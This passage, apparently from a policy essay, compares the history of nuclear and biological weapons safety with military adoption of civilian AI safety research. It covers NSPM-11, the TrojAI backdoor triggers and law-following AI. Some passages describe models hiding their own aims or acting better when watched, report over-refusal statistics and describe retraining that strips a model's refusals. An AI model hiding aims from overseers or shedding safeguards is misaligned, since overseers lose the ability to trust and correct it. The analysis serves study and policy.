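The evidence of adoption in name only is firmer for a device that protects against accidents. Fire, lightning or a crash can send stray current to a bomb's detonators. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) describes a system, developed by Sandia in 1972, that seals the critical electrical parts behind a barrier. Power can enter only through two switches called *strong links*. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when the weapon is on the right flight path. An accident has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting past each switch and, if the two are independent, less than a one in a million chance of getting past both, which is the standard the Pentagon had set in 1968. A *weak link*, such as a capacitor that fails at a fairly low temperature, disables the weapon before a fire becomes hot enough to defeat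 the switches.

The first bomb with this system went to NATO bases for use on ageing F-4 fighters, which could not send the coded signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it at the last practical moment, when they unlocked the bomb. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch at loading, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two protections missing. By the arithmetic above, that raised the chance of failure in an accident from one in a million to as much as one in a thousand, even though the bomb's specifications still met the standard.

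More often, the services were slow to install new devices. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Stevens writes that a kit that would have made such bombs respond better to the accident already existed, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. In 1974, when two NATO members were fighting each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the short-range weapons in Europe still had no locks.

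That year Sandia's engineers proposed refitting the older bombs with strong and weak links. The first opposition came from two of Sandia's own vice-presidents, who argued that a refit would imply that the laboratory had made mistakes, and that the money should go to new designs. Another vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission anyway. He recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over ten years and meanwhile keep them on alert only where national security absolutely required it. Stevens says the response was mostly delay, disguised as detailed safety studies. By 1990 the engineers had shown their evidence, including burnt circuit boards, to about 5,000 people.

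One of the weapons that worried them was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. A fire on the runway might scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In 1988 a Sandia vice-president invited the senior officials responsible for nuclear weapons to a briefing and got no reply. Sandia's president wrote a letter in 1989, but he softened it and sent it to a lower-ranking official to preserve good relations. He got no reply either. The first progress came when Senator John Glenn, in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, happened to hear the briefing and offered to raise it with the Secretary of Energy. In the spring of 1990 the heads of the three laboratories told Congress they were concerned. The *Washington Post* published the story in late May, and on 8 June the Secretary of Defense took the missile off the alert bombers.

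The physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes reported to the House Armed Services Committee that December, too late to have prompted the grounding of the SRAM-A. Their report showed how far the refits had fallen behind. Eighteen years after Sandia developed the strong-link system, only 52 percent of the stockpile had it. Faster computers had also allowed the laboratories to simulate explosions in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed.

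The panel also examined the Navy's choice of explosive for its Trident II missile. Ordinary high explosive can go off in an impact at 100 miles an hour, while a safer kind withstands impacts of up to about 1,200. But the safer kind has only two-thirds as much energy for its weight. To use it, the Navy would have had to accept slightly smaller nuclear yields, lose perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or carry seven warheads instead of eight. In 1983 it kept the ordinary explosive. The panel asked for a review and suggested that the country might redesign the missile, but the government never redesigned it.

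Nobody knows how many accidents these efforts prevented. Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authorisation, despite many accidents and close calls. Good engineering must have helped, but luck probably did too, because the stockpile lacked most of that engineering for decades.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

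In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent a summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, where the Army developed biological weapons. An officer told him that these weapons could kill large numbers of people much more cheaply than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that their low cost was a reason to abandon them. The United States was rich and already had nuclear weapons, so it would gain little from a cheap weapon of mass destruction, while poorer enemies could copy its work and gain a great deal.

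Over the next few years Meselson lobbied officials and helped to organise a petition by about 5,000 scientists, with no visible result. Then in 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson sent him papers on the subject, and a panel of the president's science advisers recommended giving up the weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence. He extended the ban in February 1970 to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, after Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing for that.

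Nixon also had other reasons for giving up biological weapons. Doing so let him answer critics of American tear gas and herbicide use in Vietnam while keeping both, which the Army was using. Still, the weapons he gave up worked. Large military trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological agents could infect people across a wide area. This is the clearest case of outsiders affecting whether a state has a weapon, although Meselson was one of several influences and his argument succeeded because it was about American advantage.

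The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in an organisation called Biopreparat that appeared to make civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a civilian biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had pushed for the expansion. He persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce better weapons, and the programme also brought money to his field.

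In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years Meselson found this explanation plausible. He led a team there in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant. Even an expert with strong reasons to care about the treaty had not been able to tell from abroad that the Soviet Union was breaking it.

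Biological weapons provide mixed evidence for adaptationism, the theory that rivalry pulls states back to any technology they neglect. As the theory's supporters would expect, the Soviet Union did not follow the United States in giving up these weapons. But the United States did not return to them when it came to suspect Soviet cheating, and it does not seem to have suffered for this. Its nuclear arsenal probably already deterred an attack, so biological weapons would have added little, although no war between the two countries tested this.

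### Scientists' networks in the Cold War

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists changed Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. Many of these contacts took place at the Pugwash conferences on arms control, which began in 1957.

A ban on all nuclear tests requires a way to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors, but Soviet leaders regarded them as spies. In 1962 scientists from both countries proposed sealed automatic instruments that would record tremors without anyone visiting. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of the instruments, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the total ban failed. In 1963 the two governments and Britain banned tests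 in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's borders. Both superpowers continued testing underground.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 without waiting for the Americans. In 1986 his adviser Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, helped American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, which countered the common American objection that nobody could verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the pause several times although his generals disliked it, then resumed testing in February 1987 because the United States had not joined him. The scientists may have helped to prolong the pause, but it lasted only eighteen months.

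Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat the missile shield President Reagan had proposed in 1983, so the Soviet Union did not need to build its own. Gorbachev still refused to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on the shield. In early 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly urged Gorbachev to drop this condition, and he did so the same month.

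Sceptics reply that Soviet leaders used the scientists to justify what they already wanted to do. The state decided who could attend the conferences. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending, and he could choose advisers who agreed with him. This seems to explain why he wanted arms control better than it explains the form arms control took. Khrushchev's offer of sealed instruments repeated a proposal that scientists had made a few months earlier, and he is unlikely to have thought of it himself. So there is better evidence that scientists influenced how the two sides would verify an agreement than that they made a leader want one.

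Evangelista argues that scientists' influence depended on the political system. Few scientists could reach the leader in the centralised Soviet system, but a leader they convinced could impose the policy. As Gorbachev opened up politics, more people got a hearing, including opponents of arms control, and he found it harder to carry out his decisions. Scientists in the United States could get a hearing more easily, but they found it harder to have a lasting effect. Access also helped scientists with the opposite aims, such as the physicist Edward Teller, who encouraged Reagan to pursue the missile shield.

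### The conditions for outside influence, and how AI differs

Four conditions recur in these cases: access, a finding that serves the state's or the service's interest, a political patron, and some means of verification.

The people who had influence had usually seen the weapons or could talk to those who controlled them. Iklé examined hardware at Sandia, and Meselson had been to Fort Detrick. Such access may be easier to get in AI, because militaries adapt commercial models that civilian researchers can also test, whereas outsiders could never buy and test a warhead. But researchers who test the commercial version of a model still cannot see the classified data or the operations in which a military uses it.

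Findings were much more likely to be adopted when they offered the service or the state something. The locks made it easier to put weapons near the front, and Meselson could explain why biological weapons helped America's enemies more than America. The Navy refused the safer explosive, which would have meant giving up one warhead in eight. Changes to AI have an advantage, since replacing software is usually cheaper than opening up thousands of bombs. However, Sandia's engineers could test whether a switch held in a fire, then combine the odds for two independent switches to get a number like one in a million. Nobody can yet put a model's dangerous behaviour behind two independent switches, and it is harder to persuade a general without a comparable estimate.

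Every major success also needed a politician who could overrule the services. Kennedy withheld weapons from NATO until he got the locks he wanted, and Senator Glenn took to the cabinet a warning that officials had left unanswered. The engineers had been right about the older bombs since 1974, but they achieved little without a politician's support. That support was not enough for lasting change, because politicians' attention fades. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that the services installed safety refits promptly, which helps to explain why some weapons in Europe still lacked locks twelve years after Kennedy's order.

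Verification matters most when one state's restraint depends on another's. The 1963 test ban covered tests that each side could detect from a distance, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. AI resembles the biological case. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that states are unlikely to agree limits on AI in nuclear weapons, because checking compliance would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. It adds that each state can still reduce the risks of its own systems, for example by first using AI where there is time for human review and where a failing system can be isolated. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States locked its nuclear weapons without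 needing Soviet consent, and a state can likewise require a second person's code before an AI system can fire.

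## What "safe" means to a military and to a civilian researcher

Nuclear safety measures had a better chance of adoption when they also benefited the armed services. Under Premise 3, which extends this pattern to AI, states adopt only the safety findings that serve the mission. How much this matters depends on how much civilian safety research already serves a mission. A good deal of it is about making AI work, which an army also wants.

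### Four definitions in a presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it the administration's most comprehensive statement on AI in defence and intelligence. Any AI that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies adopt must have four properties:

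- *Reliability* is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- *Robustness* is the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including conditions that the designers did not intend.
- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed".

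A civilian researcher would recognise all four but would usually ask for more. Engineers define reliability in much the same way, but they distinguish it from safety. A rifle that fires every time someone pulls the trigger is reliable, even if it is pointed at a bystander. Khlaaf and Myers West use the standard engineering definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and they include risks to human life and the environment. A system can therefore perform exactly as required and still be unsafe, if the requirements leave out risks to people living nearby.

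Robustness is the closest match between the military and civilian meanings of "safe". Civilian researchers also study whether an image classifier trained on clear photographs still works in fog, or after someone has altered a picture to fool it. However, the definition of robustness does not set a required level of performance, so each programme has to choose its own.

Steerability corresponds to alignment with whoever gives the instructions. The gap between the military and civilian meanings of "safe" is wider here, because some civilian researchers also want a model to respect the interests of people who never gave it an instruction. The memo describes objectives only as "given", so a model would be equally steerable whether a commander directed it to protect a convoy or to shell a hospital.

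The civilian counterpart of controllability is human oversight, which includes being able to correct or shut down a system that resists. Many civilian researchers also want auditors, courts or developers to have some power to check the operator. The memo reserves control for the government and requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without their approval, disable or alter a system they depend on.

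None of the four definitions limits what a system is for or mentions the people it might harm, so an engineer could satisfy all of them without ever thinking about a bystander. Other parts of the memo partly fill this gap. They require AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable law, forbid agencies to use them to censor free speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and keep commanders accountable for civil liberties. The memo also defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". But its privacy provisions refer to American citizens, so a foreigner in a war zone has to rely on the law of war, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, says the memo pays "lip service" to constitutional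 rights. That may be too harsh, since the memo does name who is accountable.

### Three questions and four cases

People who disagree about whether a military AI system is safe are often answering different questions. One is whether the system does what its operator wants. Another is whether what the operator wants is lawful, and a third is whether it is good. The answers can come apart, as in these invented cases:

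| Case | Does the system do what its operator wants? | Is what the operator wants lawful? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A targeting aid mistakes farm lorries for rocket launchers | No | Yes, if the aim is to hit launchers | Depends on the war |
| A model obeys an order to bomb a village in reprisal | Yes | No | No |
| An accurate model tracks the movements of a whole population | Yes | Depends on the country | Most civil liberties groups would say no |
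| A planning model secretly pursues an aim of its own | No | Yes, if the plan is lawful | Depends on the plan |

The army and the civilian researcher both want to fix the targeting aid. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that military systems using models from civilian settings may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

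They may still disagree about which mistakes to fix. Suppose the aid scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. One setting misses 2 launchers and flags 19 civilian lorries, and another misses 19 launchers and flags 2 lorries. A commander whose base is under rocket fire may prefer the first setting, while the lorry drivers would certainly prefer the second. Both settings make 21 mistakes and are 97.9 percent accurate, so a test that reports only accuracy would not show the difference between them.

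The commander has a legal reason to care about the drivers. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that international humanitarian law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. A commander is therefore to blame for what a system does, however sophisticated it is, if nobody can reliably understand it in the setting where it is used. This makes predictability a legal requirement as well as a military one, but it does not settle how many lorries are too many.

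A planning model with its own aims would alarm a general as much as a civilian researcher. If it quietly favoured operations that kept it in service, it would be disobeying the chain of command. Generals and researchers might disagree about how much time to spend ruling this out, since the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. But methods for detecting hidden aims would be useful in any mission, and premise 3 gives no reason to expect a military to ignore them.

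Premise 3 is a serious problem in the other two cases. The model that bombs the village and the model that tracks the population are both reliable and steerable, so their operators have nothing to repair. The surveillance case is harder, because the memo's ban on unlawful surveillance would not help if a legislature had authorised the tracking or a government lawyer had found a reading of the law that allowed it.

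Research that fixes the first kind of fault can also make these two cases worse. If a civilian researcher finds a way to recognise faces in poor light, the population tracker will lose fewer people at night. If another finds a way to make a model follow instructions exactly, the model will carry out the reprisal as the officer ordered it. So outsiders are not necessarily safer when a military adopts a safety method.

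### What militaries pay for

Security bodies fund research on AI faults that also affect civilian systems. NSPM-11 tells agencies to prioritise research on its four properties and calls for a range for testing AI for national security uses. Such funding predates the memo and has come mainly from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-term research, and IARPA, its equivalent for the intelligence agencies.

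In 2013 researchers at Google and several universities reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. An enemy could use the same weakness to disguise a tank. DARPA later set up a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) to study defences. Its teams released a public platform for testing models against such attacks, along with more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool systems that detect objects. These tools make it easier to find out that a defence fails, but they don't guarantee that a model will resist deception.

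IARPA's TrojAI programme also followed a civilian discovery. In 2017 researchers at New York University showed that someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a hidden trigger, such as a sticker that makes the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests miss it. TrojAI's teams looked for tampering by analysing a model's internal numbers or searching for inputs that act as triggers. These methods detected many planted triggers, but the programme found no method that works for every model.

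DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded research on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. Its managers reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, so an analyst who can already see that a picture shows a bridge would not benefit from one.

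GARD and TrojAI are good evidence of transfer, because in both a state funded work on a problem that civilian researchers had found first. But armies have always worried about camouflage and sabotage, so their own engineers would probably have found these weaknesses within a few years. All three programmes also fit premise 3, since each deals with a fault that could make an operator lose.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes a NATO research group that is studying how to use commercial models. The group notes that these models may behave in ways that are especially unwelcome in military use, such as hallucinating (making things up) or showing political bias. Civilian users complain about both, so military and civilian researchers have plenty of shared work to do.

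### What civilian methods lack against an enemy

Even a method that a military wants may not be ready for military use. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, examines which civilian engineering methods Europe's armed forces could adopt and what is still missing.

Sofia and colleagues give the example of software that looks for situations in which a self-driving system fails. It generates simulated road scenes, scores each by how close the car comes to a crash, and uses the scores to search for worse ones. Engineers have tried it with the car-parts company DENSO on automatic emergency braking. In principle, a military could keep the search and change the score, so that the software looks for the kind of jamming that pushes a drone furthest off course. They consider the search mechanism directly transferable,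 but so far it has been used in civilian driving.

An opponent is the main thing missing from civilian tests. Unlike fog, an enemy will deliberately look for the inputs that the testers left out, using decoys, false sensor signals or corrupted training data. A safety argument based on tests in favourable conditions therefore no longer holds once someone attacks the system. The white paper proposes adding threat analysis at the design stage and monitoring for manipulation once the system is in use.

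Another gap is that military software has to keep changing. A platform certified in 2025 may later carry AI models trained on data from 2040. Nobody can repeat the whole certification for every update, so engineers need a way to identify which parts of the old safety argument an update affects and retest only those.

The white paper also describes a difference in what counts as safe behaviour. In classical safety engineering, a system should stop when conditions go beyond those its designers checked. A delivery robot that loses track of its location can wait on the pavement, but if an air-defence system stops during an attack, the missiles get through. Militaries therefore often want a system to continue in a degraded state, and may want it to accept more risk during a mission than before one. Sofia and colleagues try to keep some of the civilian caution. When a system loses contact with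 its operator, they want it to fall back on limited behaviour that its designers specified in advance, and to return control as soon as it can.

fortiss offers itself as a partner for this work, so it has an interest in presenting the gaps as ones that research can close. Still, the paper is candid that much of its evidence comes from civilian use. Civilian researchers who want armies to adopt their methods could improve their chances by testing them against someone who is trying to break them.

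### What militaries resist

Many commercial models decline requests that their developers consider dangerous, the civilian safety measure that soldiers notice most. EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for the military, asked US Army veterans to write 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put the questions to 31 public models in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7 percent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5 percent. The researchers conclude that a model "must not refuse to answer" a soldier's legitimate query.

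These figures are weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary military questions, because the veterans were looking for questions likely to cause trouble and EdgeRunner sells an alternative. But the complaint is reasonable. A soldier may need to know how terrorists operate to stop them. A model that refuses because the topic is violent blocks lawful requests as well as unlawful ones, and a commander will conclude only that the tool does not work.

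One result is evidence against premise 3. EdgeRunner built one of its military models on an open model from OpenAI. The original refused 97.0 percent of the veterans' questions and the military version refused 96.7 percent, so OpenAI's safety training survived almost intact in a military product, even though it did not serve the mission. Civilian choices can therefore shape the design of a military system by default. The effect may not last, because EdgeRunner regards the refusals as a defect and is trying to remove them.

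Militaries also object to delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and some time-critical defences would be exempt. On The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, an officer discusses strikes in which an AI has written the recommendation and the whole cycle takes less than 90 seconds. Five seconds would be a small part of that cycle, but too short to check much. A longer delay would protect civilians better and meet more resistance. The Cove article also says that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet when approving such a strike.

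Limits on use are a more mixed case. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the law should set these limits, not the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone. It wants a person to take part in every decision to use lethal force, and AI systems to explain their recommendations in terms people can read. DARPA has paid for research on explanations, but requiring a human decision slows every engagement.

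Some of the resistance is to outsiders rather than to limits themselves. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, argues that legal and ethical constraints work better when designers build them into a model's objectives and the steps of a command process than when outside reviewers apply them from time to time. This gives civilian researchers a chance to contribute if they can offer a working design. But if a later commander loosens a built-in limit, there may be no outside reviewer to notice.

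### Machines that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise kind of refusal than refusing by topic. It concerns AI agents, defined as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. The paper says an agent in a high-stakes government role should be loyal to the people who instruct it but refuse to break the law for them. An *AI henchman*, by contrast, breaks the law whenever that would benefit its principal. It may still obey most laws most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police.

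In a hypothetical scenario set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the opposing candidate. Human officers might refuse because they think the order is wrong or because they could go to prison. The AI agents have neither reason to refuse. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them will not. If machines replace these people, the leader needs fewer accomplices.

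O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to show that an agent follows the law before putting it in such a role. The agent would have to respect the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, though not every minor regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. Earlier writers imagined translating laws into computer code, which would be hopeless for most laws.

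The difficult part is deciding what the law requires. An agent that relies on its own reading may reach strange conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many questions about executive power never reach a court. The American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes reject the president's interpretation, although this is what the 2032 story calls for.

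The law of war adds further difficulties. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, a philosophical article from the US Military Academy at West Point, points out that there are different kinds of legal rules, that their words change meaning with context, and that applying them can require reasoning about a whole situation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to a machine. These difficulties may trouble commanders less than philosophers. Schieman acknowledges that commanders want a machine whose actions comply with the law, whether or not it follows rules in any deeper sense.

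The main military objection is that a weapon must not override a commander's decisions. An officer who cannot be sure that a weapon will fire cannot rely on it when planning. An enemy who learned what stops it from firing could fake those conditions, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries. And if commanders are responsible for what their weapons do, as Filler argues, they can reasonably ask to make the decisions themselves.

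But armies do not apply this principle to people. Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese civilians, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed several times to help the villagers and confronted the lieutenant in charge. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a robot should refuse such orders too.

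Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone in Thompson's place at My Lai. As a *tool*, it would send back pictures. As a *coach*, it would warn the soldiers that they were attacking civilians, and it might report them to headquarters if they continued. As an *enforcer*, it would threaten to shoot. They do not recommend building a machine that overrides orders, and they expect some readers to consider one infeasible because it conflicts with American principles of command and human autonomy. A coach fits those principles better because soldiers can ignore it, but that means the men at My Lai could have ignored it too.

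The objection is convincing for a missile but much less so for an AI agent that passes on orders or plans operations. Nobody has ever relied on a missile to judge its orders, so nothing is lost if it cannot. The agent, however, replaces a staff officer who could have objected. Unless something else provides that check, the armed forces become more obedient than they were before.

The history of nuclear locks suggests how far a state might go in adopting AI that restrains its users. A coded lock enforces the president's authority over subordinates, so a president has a reason to order one. Law-following AI would restrain the president as well as subordinates. Leaders may well buy systems that stop a lieutenant from committing a war crime, or that keep a record for a court martial. They have much less reason to buy a system that can refuse their own orders, so Congress would probably have to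 require it by law.

### When civilian "safety" lowers the standard

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the AI industry's idea of safety is weaker than the one military engineers already had, and that importing it makes defence systems more dangerous. The worry discussed so far has been the opposite, that militaries take too little from civilian AI safety.

In the older method, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. The engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets the limit in a particular setting. One common scale grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failures 1 to 10 percent of the time, and the highest allows at most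 0.01 percent. If the scale applied to the targeting aid above, which is wrong about 2 percent of the time, the aid would get the lowest grade.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of *safety revisionism*, by which they mean using the same words for something looser. Some companies write safety cases to support claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the phrase or saying how likely such an event is. In cybersecurity, *red-teaming* is a realistic attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders, but in AI it usually means prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful. An official who reads that a model has a safety case and has been red-teamed may wrongly assume that it meets military standards.

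They also object to testing models in general rather than for a particular use. Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. A high score on a set of puzzles is little evidence that a model can pick out a target. Commercial models bring new weaknesses into military systems, because an enemy can study or tamper with the same models and data. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

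They are right that safety depends on use, and the three questions above lead to the same conclusion. An alignment test can show that a model follows instructions, but that does not help the village if the instruction is to bomb it. Their definition of safety explicitly includes harm from what a system is intended to do.

Their alternative has limits as well. The older method works best when engineers can estimate how often something fails, and nobody can do that reliably for a general-purpose model across all the tasks a headquarters might give it. Applied strictly, the method would keep such models out of targeting altogether. Khlaaf and Myers West might welcome that, but the Pentagon is in a hurry and will not. The two researchers also dismiss the danger of a model acting on its own aims as speculative. Traditional methods are badly suited to that danger because they were developed for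 parts such as valves, which behave the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Alignment researchers are trying to find out whether models behave better when they are being watched.

If the critique is even partly right, premise 3 understates civilian influence, because some of that influence is harmful. When an AI company publishes a general finding that its model is safe, it gives an official a reason to skip a test. Researchers can make this less likely by stating which use they tested, under what conditions, and how often the model failed.

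## Whether states can do without civilian developers, and what company limits achieve

Officials have to rely on a company's findings about a model because the company built it. Governments paid for many earlier military technologies, such as radar, rockets and nuclear weapons, and civilian uses followed. By contrast, Bowne (2023) explains in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that commercial firms fund most AI development and aim it at civilian customers. This counts against premise 2, that states can get advanced AI without the consent of civilian developers.

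Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), has described for the Council on Foreign Relations how American security agencies rely on data centres that cloud companies built and on models that AI laboratories trained. The government is among the largest customers for a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". In Nguyen's view, it cannot outbuild these companies, so it tries to manage them with contracts, penalties and competition between suppliers.

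### Why agencies buy their models

The first obstacle to a state-built model is getting enough computing power. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres, which is nearly three times what the Pentagon spends on research and development in a year. The US government could borrow that much, but the companies recover their costs from hundreds of millions of customers, while a state laboratory's only customer would be the state.

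Skilled people are also scarce. Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, far more than the civil service pays. NSPM-11, the national security memo of June 2026, directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities and to set up a reserve of outside experts they can call on.

A state model would also become outdated quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month and perhaps every week, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A ministry that took three years to train its first model would probably have a worse model than it could have bought.

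The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies include exercises in which the developers forecast the risks of upcoming models so that the Pentagon can avoid surprises, according to The Intercept. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that the companies can forecast these risks. Even if she is right, the exercises give civilian developers a formal way to tell a military about dangers they have found.

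States and AI companies depend on each other. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regard the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its slow and unfamiliar contracting. A state that can't build a frontier model can still hope that several companies will compete to sell it one.

### Ways round a reluctant developer

When a state adopts a developer's model, how many of the developer's safeguards it inherits depends on where the developer put them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model: training that shapes how the model responds, separate software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and Anthropic's usage policy.

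The effects of training are stored in the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so they stay with the model until somebody retrains it. The monitoring software may not be included when a customer runs the model on its own machines, and the policy binds only the people who agreed to it.

The quickest way for a state to get around one developer's limits is to buy from another. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). By May 2026 it had agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). A replacement model comes with its own developer's training and rules, so switching may make the state's AI more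 or less safe.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer, so the developer has almost no way to enforce its usage policy. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt such models. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army adapted one for military intelligence work. When this became public in November 2024, Meta could do little about it, and within days it opened Llama to American national security agencies.

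An open-weight model keeps its safety training only as long as its new owner wants it to. Civilian researchers showed in 2023 that a little further training can remove most of a model's refusals, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model. Without such retraining, much can survive, and the military version of an OpenAI model kept nearly all of the original's refusals. The bigger drawback for a military is that open-weight models tend to perform worse than the best closed ones. Many of the strongest are also Chinese, so an American general would worry about hidden triggers.

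A developer can also loosen its model's restrictions for a government. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Defence and intelligence customers use a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software records risk scores but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

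The Pentagon wanted more than this from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording, which does not appear in the signed contract. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but not that OpenAI agreed to provide them.

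NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also orders a plan for high-security computing centres and gives the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, a role in developing AI for national security. A model the state trained from scratch would have only the safety training the state chose to give it. Government engineers could copy published civilian methods, but they couldn't use what companies keep private unless they hired people who knew it.

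The state laboratory is the only one of these options that doesn't depend on a civilian developer's model, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. A state can get a customised version only with the developer's active help, whereas it can switch supplier as long as one company is willing.

### Whether a large project could stay secret

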